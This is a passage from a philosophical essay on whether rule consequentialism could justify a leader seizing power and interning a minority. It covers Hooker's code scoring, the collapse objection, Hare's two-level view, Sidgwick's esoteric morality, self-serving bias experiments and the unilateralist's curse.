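Scoring a code starts with the expected value of people accepting it. The available evidence must support the probabilities used, so a leader's private optimism about a coup does not improve the score of a rule permitting coups.

A rule's results include more than what people do to follow it. People who know that their neighbours accept a rule against violence may feel safer, even if nobody would have attacked them without the rule.

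Hooker assumes that about 90 per cent of people accept the code. If everyone accepted and obeyed a rule against assault, a rule about punishing assault would take effort to teach and do no good, so the best code would leave it out. He concedes that any exact percentage is somewhat arbitrary. Holly Smith points out that a code's score also depends on what the other 10 per cent believe and do. This matters a great deal for seizures of power, because 90 per cent acceptance in a country of 10 million leaves a million people who reject the code, and a coup may need only a few hundred of them. The best code must therefore include rules for stopping coups as well as a rule against attempting them.

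The last step is to subtract the cost of teaching the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a simple code with a more complicated and demanding one:

| Code | Value once people accept it | Cost of teaching it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, simple | *n* | 1 | *n* − 1 |
| B, complicated | *n* + 5 | 7 | *n* − 2 |

Code B would do more good once people had learned it, but Code A wins by one unit.

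When Hooker assesses a moral code, he counts only the burden of teaching it to children who have not yet learned one. Otherwise, the difficulty of persuading sexists or racists to change their minds would count in favour of letting them carry on. He wants the theory to endorse the same code for Mississippi in the 1960s as for Michigan, although a non-racist code would have been much harder to introduce in Mississippi, where people had grown up with a racist one. A ruling group therefore cannot defend its treatment of a minority by saying that it would find it hard to stop.

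If two codes have equal scores, Hooker prefers the one closer to conventional morality, because social changes often have unexpected consequences, most of which seem to be bad. This puts a revolutionary code at a disadvantage only when it ties with a more conventional one.

### Whether people could trust one another

Harsanyi thought the main advantage of rule utilitarianism was its effect on people's expectations and incentives. An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever doing so would produce even slightly more good than keeping it. A single broken promise usually does little damage to general trust, so that damage seldom changes the decision. A rule utilitarian asks what would happen if everyone knew that the rules permitted such breaches. People would be less sure of one another's promises and less willing to do useful work for a later reward.

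The effect is more serious when the rule is about harming people. Suppose everyone in the reformer's country knows that leaders may intern any group when the total benefit exceeds the total harm. If the fear of being next takes just 0.8 units from each of the other 9.9 million people, it cancels the surplus of 7.9 million units, even if the reforms are certain to succeed.

Philosophers disagree about whether trust would break down among act utilitarians. D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that it would, even if everyone applied the theory correctly. *Summary* (2015), a set of notes on Peter Singer's reply, quotes Hodgson's argument. Suppose everyone is a perfectly rational act utilitarian and knows that everyone else is too. I have a reason to keep a promise to you only if you are relying on it, and you will rely on it only if you think I have a reason to keep it. Each condition depends on the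 other, so the promise alone gives neither of us a reason to act on it. Harsanyi also expected trust to suffer, though he was concerned mainly with uncertainty about when people would keep their word.

Singer and David Lewis replied to Hodgson in 1972. Singer argued that people who could see the benefits of relying on one another would have reason to build a practice of honesty. Lewis described two people in separate rooms who must each press a red or a green button, with good results only if they choose the same colour. One sends a message that he has pressed red. On Hodgson's argument, the other has no reason to believe it. Lewis answered that perfectly rational utilitarians can consistently expect the truth from each other when the truth is useful, and that if they do, telling the truth has the best results. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* has since argued that an ideal act-utilitarian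 society whose members all know its principles cannot be consistently described.

Lewis seems right about the buttons, but the two people in his example want the same result, while a minority and a utilitarian ruler do not. The minority may know that the ruler is impartial and never miscalculates, and still have good reason to fear that harming them will someday do the most good. They also have reason to doubt any promise of safety, since a false promise could prevent resistance and so do more good than the truth. Even if Singer and Lewis have answered Hodgson, they have not shown that people would feel secure under a ruler who may sacrifice them.

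### Three rules about seizing power

An invented example shows how a rule consequentialist could compare three rules about seizing power. Suppose that in each of 100 countries, with 10 million people each, one leader gets a chance to seize power by interning a minority. In two countries, a seizure would prevent a disaster and produce a net benefit of 40 million units. In each of the other 98, it would lose one million units on average, which is about what the reformer's plan loses if its true probability of success is 0.55.

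If the rule is never to seize power, nobody does. If it permits seizures only to prevent disaster, the leaders in the two endangered countries act, and so do eight others who imagine or invent a disaster. If it permits them whenever the leader expects a net benefit, 40 others act. Each of the billion people in these countries loses 0.02 units to fear under the disaster rule and 0.1 under the net-benefit rule. The disaster rule is harder to teach than a flat ban because it is more complicated. The net-benefit rule is short, but it is the hardest to teach because leaders have to learn to care about strangers' losses as much as their own gains.

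| Rule on seizing power | Disasters prevented | Other seizures | Fear | Teaching | Score (millions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Only to prevent disaster | +80 | −8 | −20 | −10 | +42 |
| Whenever the leader expects a net benefit | +80 | −40 | −100 | −20 | −80 |

The net-benefit rule comes last even though every leader who follows it is trying to do good. It would still come last if the 40 extra seizures did no harm on balance, because the fear alone does more harm than preventing the disasters does good. Its defenders would have to show that people could live under it without much fear.

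The choice between the other two rules is closer than it looks in the table. If an unnecessary seizure usually leaves a dictator in office for decades, it might subtract 10 million units instead of one million. The disaster rule would then score −30 million, well below the flat ban. A rule consequentialist would also have to consider other ways of handling disasters, such as letting a parliament grant emergency powers that lapse after 60 days. If that prevented the same two disasters with fewer false alarms and no more fear, it would be better than any of the three rules.

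### Collapse and incoherence

Critics have long argued that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. If stealing would do more good than not stealing in some unusual situation, then a rule against stealing except in that situation seems better than a plain rule against stealing. The same argument applies to every such situation, so the rules end up permitting exactly what an act consequentialist would permit. On the same grounds, the reformer could ask for a rule against seizing power except in countries like his, with prospects like his.

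Hooker replies that the argument covers only what would happen if people followed the amended rule perfectly. If people must learn the rule and live with it, each new exception is one more thing to teach and one more temptation. A person who wants to steal will be quick to believe that an exception applies, and everyone else will feel less sure of their property. The same is true of power, where the temptation is greater and mistakes are harder to undo. This is a good answer, and the table illustrates it, since the net-benefit rule is the ban on seizing power with every exception an act consequentialist could want.

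But if rule consequentialism does not collapse, it may be incoherent. If good consequences are the reason for having the rules, it seems strange to follow a rule when everyone can see that breaking it would have better consequences. Hooker answers that the theory makes only two claims: the rules should be the ones with the best consequences, and these rules determine which acts are wrong. It does not include a commitment to producing as much good as possible. Rule consequentialists' basic motive can be to act in ways they can defend impartially, so they can follow a rule without contradiction even when breaking it would do more good.

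Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, thinks that this only changes the problem. On Card's view, the theory is inconsistent if it is committed to maximising the good; otherwise it relies on some other basic moral value, and there is little reason to hold it as a form of consequentialism. Hooker could accept much of this, since his main argument for the theory is that it gives a better impartial justification than its rivals do for rules most people already find plausible. But that argument will not persuade someone who starts from premise 1 and distrusts ordinary moral convictions, so the incoherence objection still has force for them.

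### How bad a disaster has to be

Berkeley's refusal to allow exceptions is open to the charge of "rule-worship", which means keeping rules even when the result is plainly disastrous. Brandt and Hooker avoid this charge by including a rule that requires people to prevent disaster, even if they have to break other rules. In practice this resembles threshold deontology, but a rule consequentialist can explain why the threshold lies roughly where it does by comparing the effects of teaching people a higher or lower one.

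Woollard discusses a difficulty that Leonard Kahn raised about this rule in 2013. In the example, a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should lie. He should also lie to save 7,999,999 people, and so on. Kahn supposes that at some point the number becomes too small to count as a disaster, and it is hard to see why one more or one fewer Londoner should matter so much. He answers that there is an exact boundary. A situation is a disaster if letting everyone break the rule in such situations has greater net value than not letting them.

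Woollard rejects the exact boundary. She first points out that what counts as a disaster depends on the rule. The torture of a single Londoner is surely enough to justify a lie, so the puzzle needs a more serious wrong, such as cutting off Harriet's finger. She then argues that Kahn has ignored the difficulty of getting people to internalise the rule. Children would find it very hard to learn a separate number for every kind of wrong, and even harder to feel that two nearly identical cases are morally very different. She compares this to teaching people that pain matters more on Tuesdays. The best code would probably leave some cases undecided. She suggests that people who break the rule in those cases might not deserve blame but should still feel a kind of moral regret.

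This is a convincing account of John's choice, but vagueness is more dangerous in a rule about seizing power. Woollard notes that an exact speed limit of 70 miles per hour can be useful, although nothing morally important happens at 71. It helps drivers avoid danger and makes penalties fairer. She thinks an exact number would have no such use in the torture case, because few people regularly face that choice and need a clear rule to restrain them. Leaders, however, are often tempted to declare a disaster. The best code may not be able to specify how many deaths make a disaster, but it can specify exactly who decides, how large a vote they need and when the emergency powers end.

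### Rivals who break the rules

A rule that would be best if nearly everyone accepted it can endanger the few people who follow it when others do not. Suppose the best code forbids political parties to keep armed guards. In a country where every other party has them, a party that obeys may not survive. Hooker evaluates moral codes on the assumption that 90 per cent of people accept them, but in some countries far fewer politicians do.

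Some rule consequentialists, including Tim Mulgan and Dale Miller, try to reduce this gap by asking what would happen if people taught the code to everyone, given that some would probably learn it badly or not at all. They then don't have to choose a percentage. Harsanyi takes the behaviour of people who reject utilitarianism as given and looks for the best common policy for those who accept it. Hooker's disaster rule also helps, since a party that faces a massacre may break the ban on guards.

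The reformer cannot easily excuse seizing power and setting up camps by arguing that a rival will do it if he does not. A code could permit him to strike first whenever he expected this, but his rival would learn the same rule. Each would then have to worry about the other's fears as well as the other's ambitions, and two leaders who both preferred peace could end up racing to seize power. A rule that permits people to resist a coup once it begins, and to guard the courts and parliament beforehand, protects them from the rival without creating this race. The case is harder when waiting makes resistance impossible. Even then, an exception for preventing disaster would permit only what is needed to stop the rival, and it is hard to see why that would include interning 100,000 people who are not taking part in the coup.

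### Whether the best code could sacrifice a minority

In the argument so far, the rules protect minorities because harming them usually has bad consequences. But a code chosen for its consequences might permit the harm.

The philosopher R. M. Hare took up this possibility in "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979). *Slaves and Citizens* (2009), a reply to him, summarises his example of two imaginary islands. On Juba, a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all, without cruel punishments. People on neighbouring Camaica are free but so poor that they regularly try to become slaves on Juba. Hare admitted that it could be right not to abolish slavery in such a place. But he thought real masters were unlikely to treat slaves humanely, and he expected owning people to corrupt the masters' consciences until any advantage disappeared. Hare judged the rightness of acts by their own consequences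 and recommended general rules for everyday decisions, but his argument also applies to choosing a code.

The people who leave Camaica choose slavery because it improves their lives, whereas the reformer's prisoners neither choose the camps nor gain from them. Hare's concession therefore does not cover internment. A harder case for a rule consequentialist is a code under which the minority loses but everyone else gains more than the minority loses.

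Suppose that a law permits the government to intern only people of a certain ancestry, who make up 1 per cent of the population, and that everyone knows this. The gains and losses are the same as in the reformer case. The majority may then feel no fear, so nothing would offset the net gain. Expectation effects therefore protect people least when the victims are easy to identify and the majority feels safe. Ex ante contractualists such as Frick reach the opposite verdict, because they find it easier to justify a harm if everyone shares the risk.

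The majority would be unwise to feel safe, because a government that can decide which ancestry counts can later change that decision. The burden of teaching also counts against the law, since children have to learn that it is wrong to harm innocent people and then learn not to apply this to some of their neighbours. If we judge a code by the effects of teaching it to everyone, the harms include bringing up the minority's own children to accept it. Hooker's figure of 90 per cent is less help here, because 99 per cent of the population could accept the code even if every member of the minority rejected it.

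Harsanyi would exclude from the total any of the majority's gains that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. The majority's enjoyment of the minority's suffering therefore adds nothing to the case for the law, but gains such as better wages or cheaper land still count.

Hooker's priority for the worst off gives the minority more protection, because the camps would make its members the worst off. But if success is certain, their welfare would need a weight of almost five to defeat the law, and "some priority" may not mean that much.

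One could instead say that the law is unfair, but Hooker sees a difficulty in treating fairness as one more good to promote, because a theory that assumes an account of fairness does not explain what fairness is or why it matters. He suggests that consequentialists could explain fairness as conformity to the practices that generally promote well-being, or well-being and equality. They could then reject a code as unfair only after working out whether it is one of those practices, and if the law had the best score, it would count as fair.

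The result also depends on why one accepts rule consequentialism. In one argument for the theory, Harsanyi imagines people choosing rules without knowing who they will be. If they had an equal chance of being anyone in the reformer's country, the law would improve everyone's prospects, as the reformer's lottery did, and they would choose it over having no such law. Brandt imagines people who know how each code would affect them and have roughly equal bargaining power. The minority would then have strong reason to refuse the law. Both philosophers used their arguments to support codes with the best consequences, but in this case only Harsanyi's argument favors the law.

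The best code may still burden a minority. It would probably tax the rich, who may be few. If one person has ten coats and another has none, giving one of the coats to the second person usually helps them more than it harms the first. A code can impose burdens like this openly, and the people who bear them remain well off. An internment law, by contrast, harms each person interned far more than it benefits anyone else.

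In the real world, then, the best code would almost certainly forbid the reformer's plan. Governments misjudge their chances of success, people fear arbitrary power, and officials who learn to disregard one group may disregard others. Some critics of rule consequentialism object that a rule against enslaving people should not depend on such facts about how people behave. Sen and Williams make a similar objection to all forms of utilitarianism, including those that judge rules instead of acts. They write that in utilitarianism people count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption. Someone might think that the ancestry law would wrong the minority even if it frightened nobody else, took no effort to teach and belonged to the highest-scoring code. That view needs another kind of reason, such as a right not to be used for other people's benefit.

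## Why many utilitarians distrust their own calculations

Someone can accept premise 1, and so think that the reformer should take power if that would raise the total, but still not believe anyone who claims that it would. Premise 5 is that the people who judge the plan are reliable and will use the power as promised. Utilitarians have raised some of the sharpest doubts about their reliability.

### Standards and methods

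A criterion of rightness is a theory's account of what makes acts right. A decision procedure is the method a person should use to choose what to do. The two can differ. For example, an investor who wants the highest return may do best by buying a broad fund and never trying to pick winning shares. The investor still measures success by the return, even though trying to maximize it with every trade would lower it.

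Chappell (2023) argues in *The Abusability Objection* that expected value is a criterion for judging actions, and that people who imagine utilitarians constantly calculating have misunderstood the theory. He thinks a plausible decision procedure is to take easy opportunities to help others without harming anyone, develop good character (including respect for ordinary moral norms), and reflect in calm moments on how to do more good, with the help of expert analysis.

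R. M. Hare worked out the best-known version of this idea, two-level utilitarianism. In his lecture *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) imagines that he has promised his children a picnic on the river when an old friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for one afternoon and wants to see the colleges. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned earlier, such as keeping promises and being kind to friends. Here the principles conflict, so he has to move to the critical level. He asks which judgement he could accept for every precisely similar situation, including those where he would be one of the children or the friend. Hare thought that anyone who did this properly would reach the same verdict as an act utilitarian. He might decide to show his friend the colleges and still feel bad about the picnic, and he thought the worse of people who could break such a promise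 without feeling bad at all.

Hare gave several reasons for relying on simple principles most of the time. People cannot learn very complicated ones, and a principle that fitted only one situation would not help in the next. He compared a person without such principles to a driver who has to work out afresh at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. Another reason, which matters more in politics, is that people under stress easily "cook" their critical thinking to suit themselves. A person in trouble may decide that a lie would do them a lot of good and harm others very little, when an impartial look at the indirect harms would show that it does more harm than good. Hare therefore wanted people to have firm dispositions against lying. He disliked calling these "rules of thumb" because an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt.

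*Philosophers*, an online profile of Hare, describes two imaginary figures from his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*. The archangel has no bias towards himself, his friends or his family. The prole cannot think critically at all and has every human weakness to an extreme degree. Real people are somewhere in between. A leader who calculates that the country would benefit from his rule claims to reason like the archangel when he has the most to gain from a mistake.

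Hare's theory doesn't strictly forbid this. A person has to judge when to follow the simple principle and when to think critically, and someone who manipulates the calculation can manipulate that judgement too. One remedy is to decide beforehand, while nothing is at stake, not to reconsider some questions.

### The conviction that one should take power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed treating the question of whether to seize power as closed. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) first suggests that humans may have evolved to start revolutions in the sincere belief that they are better than the corrupt people in charge, and then to use power for their own benefit when they get it. Nobody has to plan this, because ancestors who behaved this way would have left more descendants.

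If that is right, people would often feel that seizing power was righteous and altruistic whether or not it would help anyone else, so the feeling would be poor evidence that it would help. Suppose that 90 per cent of would-be rulers feel sure of themselves when their rule would do good, and 80 per cent feel just as sure when it would do harm. Learning that a leader feels sure should then raise someone's estimate of the chance that the leader's rule would do good only from, say, 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. The leader cannot correct for the bias by introspection, because a biased judgement feels like an accurate one.

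Yudkowsky concludes that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it would benefit the tribe. He thinks this wording may be wiser than a rule about when seizing power merely seems to benefit the tribe, because some people would answer that in their own case the benefit is real.

The rule is itself consequentialist, and he doesn't claim that it is a basic moral truth. Its justification depends on how the minds that follow it tend to go wrong. He would not apply it to a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates and had no inbuilt tendency to be corrupted by power. Creatures that overestimated the harm they did to others would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. He also considers telling philosophers that no human being could ever be certain that murdering one person would save five. He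 rejects this reply as a dodge because people do face terrible choices, and any legal system embodies some answer to how many innocent people may go to prison so that the guilty do too.

The evolutionary story is speculative, and Yudkowsky mentions "historical statistics" on this kind of reasoning without giving any. His conclusion needs only the weaker claim that people's errors tend to favour themselves, whatever the cause. That claim is also a reason to distrust people already in power, who have a motive to believe that only they can prevent chaos.

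### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Psychologists have tested the weaker claim with small stakes. In 1997 Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked 20 students each to assign one task to themselves and another to a student they would not meet. One task gave a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. Sixteen took the better task, though only one of the 20 said afterwards that this was the most moral choice. In a second study, the experimenters suggested that tossing a coin would be fair and supplied one. Ten students tossed it, and nine of them ended up with the better task. A fair coin would give nine or more of ten students the better task only about 1% of the time.

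Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues reported another experiment in 1995, in which pairs of participants played the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident and tried to settle it. Everyone read the same evidence and could earn a bonus for accurately predicting what a real judge had awarded, yet plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did. When participants knew their roles before reading the evidence, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned their roles afterwards. The bias therefore seems to arise largely while people are taking in the facts, so a leader who already hopes to govern may be prone to it when reading any report.

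Batson's group replicated the coin result in later studies, but the samples were small. One simple remedy for dishonesty, reminding people of moral rules, has not held up well. In a 2008 experiment, people cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but the reminder made no detectable difference when 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with nearly 5,800 participants in a study published in 2018.

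The experiments with raffle tickets and mock lawsuits support the claim that people misjudge fairness and likelihood in their own favour when they have something to gain. But they cannot show how large the error would be in a leader planning to intern 100,000 people. The much larger stakes of a coup might make people more careful, or might give them a stronger motive to deceive themselves.

### How often an approved plan would succeed

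Even planners who can tell good plans from bad ones fairly well will approve mostly bad ones if good plans are rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of proposed seizures of power would succeed, meaning that the leader wins power, keeps the promise and carries out reforms that work. Planners approve 90 per cent of the plans that would succeed and 30 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals, they approve 45 of the 50 that would succeed and 285 of the 950 that would fail. Only 45 of the 330 approved plans would succeed, or about 14 per cent.

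The reformer's plan needs about a 60 per cent chance of success to break even. At 14 per cent, each approved plan has an expected loss of about 9.2 million units, even though the planners are three times as likely to approve a good plan as a bad one.

| Share of all proposals that would succeed | Approved, out of 1,000 | Share of approved plans that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 330 | 14% |
| 10% | 360 | 25% |
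| 20% | 420 | 43% |
| 33% | 500 | 60% |
| 50% | 600 | 75% |

The base rate is the share of all proposals that would succeed. With these planners, an approved plan breaks even only when the base rate reaches about one third. If it stays at 5 per cent, then to break even the planners must cut the share of bad plans they approve to about 3 per cent, while still approving 90 per cent of the good ones.

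More reviewers can help. If three separate groups of planners, each with the original error rates, all have to approve a plan, about 59 per cent of the approved plans succeed. With four groups the figure is 81 per cent. But this works only if the groups make their mistakes independently. If they always agree, four approvals are no better evidence than one. Advisers whom the leader has chosen, who read the same reports and will get ministries if the plan goes ahead, are likely to make the same mistakes.

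The base rate may not apply to a plan that differs from the failed ones. A leader with a disciplined party and a record of keeping promises is more likely to succeed than an average plotter. But any plan becomes unique if one lists enough of its details, and the planners of the failed coups could have listed theirs. The planners' approval already reflects what they know about the plan, so a leader who wants a better estimate has to show that similar plans have succeeded more often or that these planners have judged such plans more accurately in the past.

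### When any one of many can act

A country usually has several people who could try to seize power, such as generals, ministers and party leaders. If most of them judge correctly that it would do harm, the one who disagrees may do it anyway. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful act, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

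1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. Because one error is enough to cause the harm, the country will probably suffer it.

The problem in this example can arise even if everyone is unselfish and unbiased. In the paper's model, each person's estimate is the act's true value plus a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person wrongly approves the act about 16 per cent of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent. Even if the average estimate is accurate, the act goes ahead if the most optimistic person approves it. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated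 what the goods are worth.

The paper's historical examples include the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did. He imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards. They can also require a higher estimate of an act's value before going ahead. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead on any positive estimate, but each person in a group of two should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each person in a group of four should wait for one above 1. Or people can keep their own opinion and let a law or a vote decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action,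 defy in thought". If the ten people in the first example vote, and it takes six votes to go ahead, they wrongly approve the act fewer than two times in 10,000.

A vote among ten generals would still leave out everyone they planned to intern. The authors recognise this problem and mention that it may be better to include everyone the decision affects, either for moral reasons or to get the answer right.

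The reformer might point out that the curse can also block good reforms. If any one of ten legislators can veto a good law, the most pessimistic of them decides, and the country gets too few reforms. The paper acknowledges this and counts vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as possible examples. This is a good argument for letting a majority overrule a veto, but it does not support letting one impatient person act against the majority.

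A more serious difficulty is that many people now admire those who acted alone. The authors' example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. The authors concede that it is not clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend unilateral action. The authors suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a little extra defiance helped.

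Ellsberg is a weak precedent for a coup. He gave other people evidence and left them free to decide what to do about it, whereas a general who seizes power takes away their ability to correct him if he is wrong.

### Whether misuse counts against a theory

If people calculate the greater good so badly, perhaps they should reject a theory that appeals to it. Critics argue that utilitarianism is too easy to abuse, because it gives no weight to rights in themselves and lets anyone who imagines a large enough benefit excuse an atrocity.

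Chappell distinguishes sincere people who calculate badly from insincere people who talk about the greater good to cover up what they wanted to do anyway. He argues that neither kind of abuse shows that utilitarianism is false, since people can misunderstand or misuse true claims. He quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that any ethical standard will work badly if we suppose "universal idiocy to be conjoined with it".

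Some philosophers go further and suspect that utilitarianism is self-effacing, meaning that it recommends that people believe some other theory. Chappell answers that this could happen to any sensible theory. If a demon will torture everyone forever unless you let it brainwash you into holding false moral views, you should let it, whichever theory is true. He also thinks many rival theories are vague enough that people can interpret them to suit themselves. Rulers do abuse other moral ideas, for instance by calling a harmless minority a threat and claiming self-defence.

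He advises explaining openly that a calculation in favour of an atrocity is more likely to be wrong than right. He also supports punishing torturers without exception, even if torture might be justified in some extreme case. If millions of lives really depended on it, the torturer should be willing to go to jail. He argues that critics who tell utilitarians that their theory justifies atrocities add to the danger, because some utilitarians may believe them.

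The reply works as a defence of the theory's truth. But citizens who hear a politician argue for sacrificing a minority have to decide whether to accept that kind of argument from someone who wants power, so how often people misuse it is highly relevant. A utilitarian can consistently believe that consequences decide what is right and still vote against any candidate who uses that belief to justify opening camps.

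Chappell also claims that the decision procedure utilitarianism recommends cannot predictably lead to worse results than an available alternative, because if it did, utilitarianism would recommend the alternative. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show which procedure is best. People have to work that out with the same unreliable judgement that made them look for a procedure.

### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

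In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick drew a more troubling conclusion from people's unreliability. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reproduces the passage. He thought a community of enlightened utilitarians could safely recognise exceptions to ordinary moral rules, but in actual communities, announcing the exceptions might weaken the rules and do more harm than good. It could therefore be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

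Sidgwick compared lying with celibacy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains. It would be disastrous if everybody lied or nobody had children. Society can openly permit celibacy because most people will want to marry anyway, but if it openly permitted lying, people's reluctance to lie would fade. Seizing power resembles lying in this respect, since would-be rulers hold back partly because they and everyone else consider it illegitimate.

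This goes well beyond Hare's two levels. In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi (2021) distinguishes indirect theories, which advise people not to always reason from the basic principle, from esoteric theories, which hold that some people should not believe the principle at all. Hare's theory is indirect, since anyone may know why they are following simple rules, and he explained the reasons in public lectures.

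Bernard Williams condemned Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism". Peter Singer explains the phrase in The Joe Walker Podcast's *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets* (2023), part of which *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* reprints. Government House was the residence of a British colonial governor, and Williams pictures officials who teach simple rules to the people they rule and quietly break them when they think it best. David Luban calls Sidgwick's view "conspiratorial utilitarianism" and finds it worse than Williams's image suggests, because the elite also hides the fact that it is hiding anything.

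In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick and accept killing in a version of the transplant case where it could be kept secret. A surgeon is about to perform a delicate brain operation on a patient whose organs could save four others. She is confident that she could operate successfully, but nobody would suspect anything if the patient died. They conclude that she would be right to kill the patient, though only if she can expect perfect secrecy, and that nobody should recommend such acts. They think the conclusion seems unacceptable because acts are rarely right only if they stay secret. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the case at length in *Singer and the Noble Lie*.

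Their verdict requires the surgeon to be extremely confident that no one will find out. She saves three lives on balance, so if discovery would frighten enough people away from hospitals to cause 6,000 deaths, she has to be sure that the chance of discovery is below one in 2,000. She cannot ask colleagues to check her estimate without giving away the secret, so secrecy rules out the independent review that would make an approved plan more likely to succeed.

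Singer agrees with Williams that colonial rulers had no right to think themselves wiser than the people they governed, but denies that secret morality has to involve any such attitude. In his own example, campaigners against poverty might tell people to give away 10 per cent of their income, even if they think that many should give more, because a more demanding standard might raise less money. If anybody asked why they should stop at 10 per cent, Singer would explain the reasoning and encourage them to give more. This openness makes the case very different from that of the surgeon, whose victim must never find out. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, consider another use that involves no killing. They ask whether Sidgwick's idea could help act consequentialists with climate change, since their theory doesn't seem to condemn one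 person's emissions if those make no difference.

The interviewer, Joe Walker, could think only of noble lies that had backfired, such as official statements early in the Covid-19 pandemic that masks did not work. He acknowledged that successful ones might have stayed hidden. When he asked Singer for a successful example, Singer could not name one on the spot, though he thought there must be some.

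De Lazari-Radek and Singer attacked Brad Hooker's version of rule consequentialism, and he replied in the same year. His reply, *Publicity in morality* (Hooker, 2010), defends the view that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for public acceptance and for justifying one's conduct to others. He points out that on the usual form of act consequentialism, an act could be right even though other people should blame and punish the person who did it. An act consequentialist can accept this, since blaming someone is a further act with its own consequences. But then the word "right" loses most of its ordinary use, which includes telling other people that they have no cause for complaint.

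### Whether a secret sacrifice can be legitimate

De Lazari-Radek and Singer show at most that a secret killing could have the best consequences. A political leader usually also claims that other people should accept the decision and obey. It is hard to see why people would be obliged to do so if they must not be told the reasons.

In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it cannot be made public without defeating its purpose. In one of his examples, a large state intends to swallow a smaller neighbour whose territory divides its own. It cannot announce the principle that large states may do this, because small states would unite against it. Kant took this as a sign that the principle is unjust.

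The test needs two corrections. Governments often have good reasons to keep details secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police raid on a local mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date. This secrecy does not make the raid unjust, because the government can openly defend the principle that police may surprise criminals. The reformer may likewise keep troop movements secret. But he also has to hide, at least from the people he intends to intern, the principle that leaders may intern innocent people whenever they expect a net benefit.

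The other problem is that power makes the test easier to pass. Kant himself wrote that a ruler who knows his power is irresistible can announce that he will punish rebellion with death, since announcing this will not defeat his purpose. By the same reasoning, a large state could publish its plan to annex neighbours that have no allies, and a ruler with a loyal army could publish his order to open the camps. Announcing these policies to people who cannot resist them would not justify them.

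Kant also had in mind an ideal, rational public, whose judgement would not depend on who had the army. A utilitarian could try to satisfy even this public with a very general principle, such as that any means are acceptable if they serve the utilitarian ideal, and the public might at least find that plausible. But Kant thought passing the test was necessary for justice but not sufficient, so a leader who passes it this way has still not shown that the plan is just.

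Cholbi gives a reason for openness that doesn't assume secrecy is wrong. He accepts that consequentialists can answer many common objections to esoteric morality. For instance, they can agree not to blame people for breaking a principle those people were never supposed to know. But any moral theory creates both benefits and burdens, and the people who bear a burden usually know best how heavy it is. He compares this with becoming a parent, which parents cannot fully describe to someone who has never had a child. People can misjudge their own burdens, as Dickens's Scrooge does when he complains about what morality requires of him, but an assessment still has to begin with their testimony.

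The reformer case contains a figure of this kind, since somebody decided that each interned person loses 20 units. If the true loss is 40, the break-even probability rises from about 0.60 to about 0.70. Planners who have never been in a camp are badly placed to choose between these figures, and they cannot ask the minority openly without revealing their plan.

Cholbi concludes that a justified moral theory must be entirely open to public scrutiny, because its parts depend on one another for their justification. The point about burdens doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A government could ask former prisoners what detention was like without telling them which moral theory it would apply to their answers. The prisoners could then correct its estimate of their loss without being able to object to how it used that estimate.

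A public defence of the plan counts for little unless the minority can find mistakes in it and act on them. Citizens who hear the plan before the seizure of power can challenge the estimates, suggest alternatives and refuse to take part. Afterwards, even if the leader explains everything honestly, nobody will be able to act on a mistake they find.

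## Who accepts harm for the greater good

Premise 5 concerns the people who judge that a minority must suffer and who will hold power afterwards. Someone who accepts this harm may care about everyone equally, or may be less bothered than others by hurting people. Psychologists have tried to tell these attitudes apart, mostly by asking the public about imaginary cases.

### Approving of a sacrifice

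Most of this research has used trolley-style dilemmas. In the footbridge case, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. Researchers usually called approval of the push a "utilitarian" judgement, a label that suggests the people who approve care more than most about the general good.

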